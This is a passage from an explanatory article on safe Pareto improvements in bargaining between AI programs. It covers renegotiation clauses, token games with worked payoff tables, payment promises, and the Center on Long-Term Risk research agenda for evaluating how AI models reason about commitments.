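More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that renegotiate repeatedly, where each round starts from the result of the last and makes both players strictly better off. Each player may concede only a tiny amount per round because they expect the other to concede almost everything by the final round. The paper proves that in a broad class of bargaining games, for any margin above the minimum, however small, there are beliefs consistent with its assumptions under which both players end up within that margin.

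The guarantee rules out results worse for either side than its worst efficient outcome, but it can still leave a lot of value unclaimed. In an example from Macé and colleagues, two countries can divide a territory worth 100 or fight a war that costs each of them 50. Each country's worst efficient outcome is to give up the whole territory and get 0. The guarantee ensures that neither country gets less than 0, but they may still fail to share the 100.

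Even the minimum can encourage bolder demands. Once the payoff from a clash is −1, a player who expects the other to make a demand loses nothing by making one too, which is why everybody demands at that point in the table for the attack game. DiGiovanni acknowledges a related flaw in the 2024 program, which offers the fallback to any program of the same type, however aggressively that program bargains, so the other side has little to lose by asking for more. He expects that making the offer conditional would fix this, but that still needs to be checked formally.

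### Promises that others can check afterwards

A representative that treats a harmless clash as if it were a war has to be transparent, because the other side must verify what it is really pursuing. Human decision-makers can rarely be that transparent, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, looked for improvements that rely only on promises whose violation an observer could detect by watching the game. Courts or reputations could enforce such promises.

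The simplest method is disarmament, a promise not to use certain actions. Deciding whether a game has a safe improvement of this kind is NP-complete. Another is a token game, in which the players write down moves that mean nothing in themselves and promise to act in the real game according to the result.

Their example is a dispute over a sea passage, which each country can claim with its navy or by an announcement. If both send their navies, each gets −10. Without any promises, the countries claim only the disputed part of the passage. Claiming the other country's waters too would cause outrage if only one side did it, but if both do, and only one sends its navy, the total payoff is higher. The token game makes use of these otherwise unused outcomes:

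| What the countries choose | Payoffs by default | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff v in the default game becomes 0.6v + 2. Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 in the last row, but their formula gives −4. The countries produce the new payoffs by lottery. To get 5 and 2, they receive 8 and −1 with probability two thirds, and −1 and 8 with probability one third. To get −4 each, they receive either 2 each or −10 each with equal probability. Because the change only rescales each country's payoffs, their incentives stay the same. The countries can play the token game themselves, and neither has to pretend to dislike anything.

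This method can't reduce the damage from a clash in the attack game. When one player demands and the other yields, the payoffs of 3 and −1 are efficient, so a safe improvement can't change them. A rescaling that keeps both 3 and −1 fixed also fixes every other payoff, including the −4. The clause in the attack game therefore has to rely on players who keep treating a clash as dangerous.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the players also promise to burn some of their own payoffs or to pay each other. Burning makes safe improvements possible in some games that would otherwise have none, because preserving the incentives may require an outcome to get better for one player and stay the same for the other. Payments help more. In a version of Chicken, they raise each player's payoff in a crash from −9 to −2. A player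 who drives straight against one who swerves still gets 5, and the one who swerves gets 3 instead of 1. In experiments on randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did.

The players could also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result of the token game. Under mild assumptions, this allows a safe improvement in essentially every game where the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total. The game of demanding or yielding meets that condition, but the players need a buyer as well as a way to enforce their promises.

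### The current research agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026. The agenda assumes that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements if they still can. It addresses the danger that AI systems or their developers will rule out these improvements by accident, for example by making a crude commitment too early.

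One part of the agenda tests whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, overlook an obvious safe improvement, or reject one because they misunderstand the other side's incentives. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for these tests and a rough standard for which failures are unambiguous. The agenda advises caution in using the results to change models, because training them to delay commitments could also delay the commitments that a safe improvement needs.

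Another part of the agenda is to work out when agents would agree to an improvement and what might prevent them. As a precaution, for instance, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. That rule would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal during a conflict in which nobody was left to approve it. The last part of the agenda is to prepare for AI systems to do more of the research. DiGiovanni had found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these concepts, even when given a lot of background, and planned a benchmark to measure which tasks they could be trusted with.

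The agenda also lists weaknesses in the existing theory. The 2024 result assumes that players commit at the same time. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but a player who moves first might influence what the other commits to. The result also requires each side to verify how the other's program would have responded to a different program. Surrogate goals might avoid that requirement, because the other side would only need to verify the change of goal.

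The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation may also be false. A player who fears being manipulated might avoid studying the other program closely and check only whether it contains a renegotiation clause. The player could then treat the clause as a sign of weakness and demand more from any program that has it.

Oesterheld has raised a more basic objection, which the agenda calls the justification gap. A safe improvement is better for everyone than a particular default, but players can also choose programs other than the default and its improved version. Two demanding programs do better with the clause than without it, but both players would do better still with programs that cooperate. Showing that the clause improves on the demanding program therefore doesn't show that either player should submit a demanding program at all. The 2024 paper partly closes this gap, because its renegotiation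 programs can improve on any default program.
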